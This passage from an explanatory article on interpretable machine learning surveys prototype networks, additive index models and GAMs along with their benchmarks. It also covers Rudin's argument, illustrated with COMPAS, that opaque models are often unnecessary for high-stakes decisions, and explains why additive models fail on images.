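Several designs try to improve prototypes. *Diverse by Design* assigns each of a species' ten prototypes to a separate part of the network, with each part specialising in different spatial relationships, and adds a loss that steers prototypes towards the bird. According to the overview *xAI-CV* (2025), PIP-Net learns to score patches directly instead of learning abstract vectors, then uses the highest-scoring training patches as prototypes. Its explanations take the form "this is X because it contains patches A, B and C".

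Even a good pair of patches doesn't show which features made them match. Two striped wings could match because of their colour, the spacing of the stripes or the texture of the feathers. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a separate explanation of each prototype after ProtoPNet has finished training. This helps, but it relies on the kind of after-the-fact explanation that ProtoPNet was designed to make unnecessary.

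Measures of consistency and stability can show that a prototype marks different body parts in different images, but a prototype that always marks the wing could still match wings that look different to a person. Only a test with people can measure whether the matched wings look alike to them.

### Adding up curves

A network needs many layers to extract a recognizable feature, such as a wing, from a photograph. The columns of a table, such as age or income, already have a clear meaning, so a much simpler interpretable network can use them directly.

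Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed one such design. They also called it an explainable neural network, or xNN, but it has little in common with the XNN of Qi and colleagues beyond the name. It reads a row of measurements x and computes

f(x) = μ + γ_1 h_1(β_1 · x) + γ_2 h_2(β_2 · x) + … + γ_K h_K(β_K · x).

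Each β_k is a list of weights, one per measurement, and β_k · x is the weighted sum of the measurements. Each h_k is a small neural network that turns this sum into another number. Each γ_k scales the contribution of the corresponding network, and μ is a constant.

Because h_k has a single input, a person can plot everything it does as one curve by feeding in a range of values and multiplying the outputs by γ_k. Next to the curve, they draw a bar for each weight in β_k to show which measurements go into the weighted sum. A rising curve means that a larger sum raises the prediction, and a flat curve means that the sum has no effect.

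An L1 penalty on the β and γ weights removes unneeded measurements and whole curves. In one simulation, the researchers generated data from a straight line in one measurement, a quadratic in another and a cubic in a third, and added two irrelevant measurements. An xNN with room for five curves used three, each taking the correct measurement as input, and switched off the other two curves.

For an example with two curves, take a network that predicts the area of a rectangular field from its length and width. It can do this exactly with

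0.25 × (length + width)² − 0.25 × (length − width)².

The sides of a field 8 metres long and 5 metres wide have a sum of 13 and a difference of 3. The first curve contributes 0.25 × 169 = 42.25 and the second −0.25 × 9 = −2.25, for a total of 40 square metres. The first curve shows that the area grows with the sum of the sides, and the second shows that, for a given sum, the area shrinks as the sides become more unequal.

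Vaughan and colleagues found this pattern in a trained network. Their simulated data included a product of two measurements, and the xNN represented the product with two quadratic curves, one with weights of the same sign and one with weights of opposite signs. Its mean squared error on new data was 0.0028, of which random noise accounted for 0.0025.

They also plotted each measurement's effect with all the others set to zero. In these plots, the two measurements that are multiplied together seemed to have no effect. The plots are correct, since anything times zero is zero, but a person who looked only at them would conclude that neither measurement mattered.

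A model's exact curves don't necessarily reveal the formula that generated the data. In another simulation, the true formula was e^(x_1) · sin(x_2). The xNN approximated it well, using one curve applied to −0.43x_1 + 0.33x_2 and another applied to 0.46x_1 + 0.34x_2. A reader could follow exactly how the model gets its answer and still be unlikely to guess the formula. For this reason, Vaughan and colleagues distinguish explainability from "model recoverability". They tested the xNN only on simulated data and left the comparison with opaque models to later work.

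### One curve per measurement

The curves are easier to read if each one uses a single measurement. *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)* (2020) describes this as a special case of the xNN. Statisticians have used models of this form since the 1980s under the name generalised additive models, or GAMs:

f(x) = μ + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + ….

*Neural Additive Models* (2020) uses a separate neural network for each curve. These models were about as accurate as explainable boosting machines, which build each curve from a very large number of shallow decision trees. But in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), neural additive models did only marginally better than classical GAMs, and worse on some datasets, while explainable boosting machines did well. Using neural networks for the curves therefore doesn't seem to help much in itself.

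The greater limitation is that a GAM gives a measurement the same effect whatever the other measurements are. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) illustrates this with data on bicycle rentals. In a model that lets the effect of the hour depend on the type of day, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. With five working days a week, a single curve would average these to about +141, which is too low for working days and far too high for days off.

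*GAMI-Net* (2020) adds terms for selected pairs of measurements, such as hour and working day. A pair is eligible only if at least one of its measurements already has its own curve in the model. On 20 regression datasets of 500 to 20,640 rows, GAMI-Net was about as accurate as explainable boosting machines. It tends to do better when the true curves are smooth, while boosting machines are better suited to curves with sudden steps.

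But a pair of measurements needs a surface instead of a curve, usually drawn as a coloured grid. A GAM with pairs fitted to the bicycle data spread the effect of the hour over one curve and seven surfaces. The 2026 article proposes a compromise called CALM, in which a measurement can have several curves, each with a simple condition such as "on working days".

CALM's developers asked 25 people how a prediction would change if the hour changed. Participants answered 54 percent of the questions correctly with CALM's curves and 34 percent with a curve and coloured grids. Among the 13 who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning, the scores were 65 and 31 percent. The order of the two conditions wasn't balanced across participants, so practice may have affected the difference. Even with CALM's curves, participants got nearly half of the questions wrong, yet researchers routinely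 describe such models as interpretable without testing whether people can read them.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different ways of fitting GAMs revealed different patterns in the data. Each GAM's curves describe that model exactly, but a reader who wants to learn about the patients or borrowers themselves should compare several models.

### How large the gap is on tables

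In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 runs to tune the models' settings. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data, so a model doesn't have to be opaque to be accurate. Opaque models could still be more accurate on some of the datasets.

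A much larger set of results supports the same conclusion. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 articles that had tried both GAMs and neural networks, on 430 datasets in total, and found that neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and on those with more measurements, but this advantage shrank over time and was not statistically significant in recent years.

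For small datasets in 2011, the review's statistical model gives GAMs a typical prediction error about 12 percent higher than that of neural networks, but the 95 percent interval runs from 36 percent lower to 93 percent higher. The results depended heavily on which article they came from, perhaps because some researchers put more effort into one kind of model than the other.

The neural networks in these articles were often tiny. Doohan and colleagues classed a network as large if it had at least 150 parameters, and only 35 percent of the datasets came with a full description of the network's size. Neural networks may also be the wrong models to compare GAMs with. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. A GAM can therefore match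 a neural network and still perform worse than the best opaque model.

The CALM paper makes that harder comparison on 24 datasets, using XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. XGBoost was more accurate than an ordinary GAM on 12 of the 14 datasets that involved predicting a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 that involved choosing between two classes. On the datasets where XGBoost led, CALM's conditional curves closed a median of 37 percent of the gap for quantities and 31 percent for classes. Adding one more level of conditions raised these figures to 49 and 41 percent, but the models needed about twice as many interactions between measurements. Much of the gap evidently comes from interactions, and closing it makes the model harder to read.

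The choice of interpretable model also matters. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were consistently accurate at predicting quantities, while one type of decision tree was very sensitive to imbalance between classes. The study included no opaque models, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models, but it shows how a researcher could create one by picking a weak interpretable model.

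### Rudin's case for high-stakes decisions

Rudin, who is also one of ProtoPNet's designers, objects to explaining opaque models partly because she thinks they are often unnecessary. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

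- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from a county in Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms. This is good evidence that the courts don't need COMPAS, but weaker evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is opaque as a trade secret and experts designed it without machine learning. Rudin reports that standard machine-learning methods also do about as well as interpretable ones at predicting rearrest, which is more relevant to neural networks.

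A simple model also needs fewer inputs, which leaves fewer chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, and the errors are independent, 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can see what a short rule leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

She also argues that interpretability can increase accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The researchers made larger gains by interpreting the results to find and correct errors in the data. A benchmark that trains every model once on the same dataset can't measure this benefit.

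She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both rules could apply even if opaque models are sometimes more accurate.

### Why photographs are harder than tables

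One objection is that courts and banks have tables of meaningful variables, while photographs and texts don't come with any. Rudin partly accepts this, writing that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. But *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she wrote with colleagues, says that many techniques for vision networks add interpretability without sacrificing accuracy, even on the most challenging benchmarks. It cites the ProtoPNet article, among other works, as support, though that article reports lower accuracy with four of the six underlying networks.

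Even two pixels are enough to show why an additive model can't work directly on a photograph. Suppose each pixel is either dark (0) or bright (1), and the model should detect an edge, which means that the left and right pixels differ. An additive model gives every pair a score of h_1(left) + h_2(right). The two pairs with an edge have a combined score of

h_1(0) + h_2(1) + h_1(1) + h_2(0),

and the two pairs without an edge have a combined score of

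h_1(0) + h_2(0) + h_1(1) + h_2(1).

These totals are equal whatever the curves look like, so the model can't score both edges above both plain pairs. An xNN can, because it can combine the pixels before applying a curve. For example, (left − right)² is 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise. But recognising a red-bellied woodpecker takes many more steps, from edges to stripes to a wing that could be anywhere in the picture. Each step combines the results of the previous one, and after a few steps nobody can say in advance what the numbers mean.

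A word's effect depends on the words around it, although words seem more promising because each has its own meaning. In a film review, for example, putting "not" before "bad" turns a point against the film into a point for it.

People who build a table have already done most of the work of turning raw records into useful features. A column for prior offences, for example, condenses years of court records into one number that someone expected to matter. The relationship between such columns and the outcome is often close to a sum of simple curves, so an opaque model adds little accuracy. Additive models are less accurate than opaque ones, even on tables, when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many measurements.

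A small performance gap between an additive model and an opaque one on tabular data may also mean only that both lack the same information. For the colon cancer patients, for example, the two models might predict survival equally well from the standard clinical features, but neither could use information about tumour cells next to fat until someone added a column for it.

In ProtoPNet and the networks with sparse final layers, opaque layers turn a photograph's pixels into features, and only the final sum is interpretable. This design keeps the accuracy gap to a few percentage points on bird classification.

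On the retinal task, classifiers that use human-defined measurements still perform far worse than the best opaque network. If the task were high-stakes, Rudin's stricter rule would allow the opaque network, and the weaker rule would require its owner to publish the comparison.
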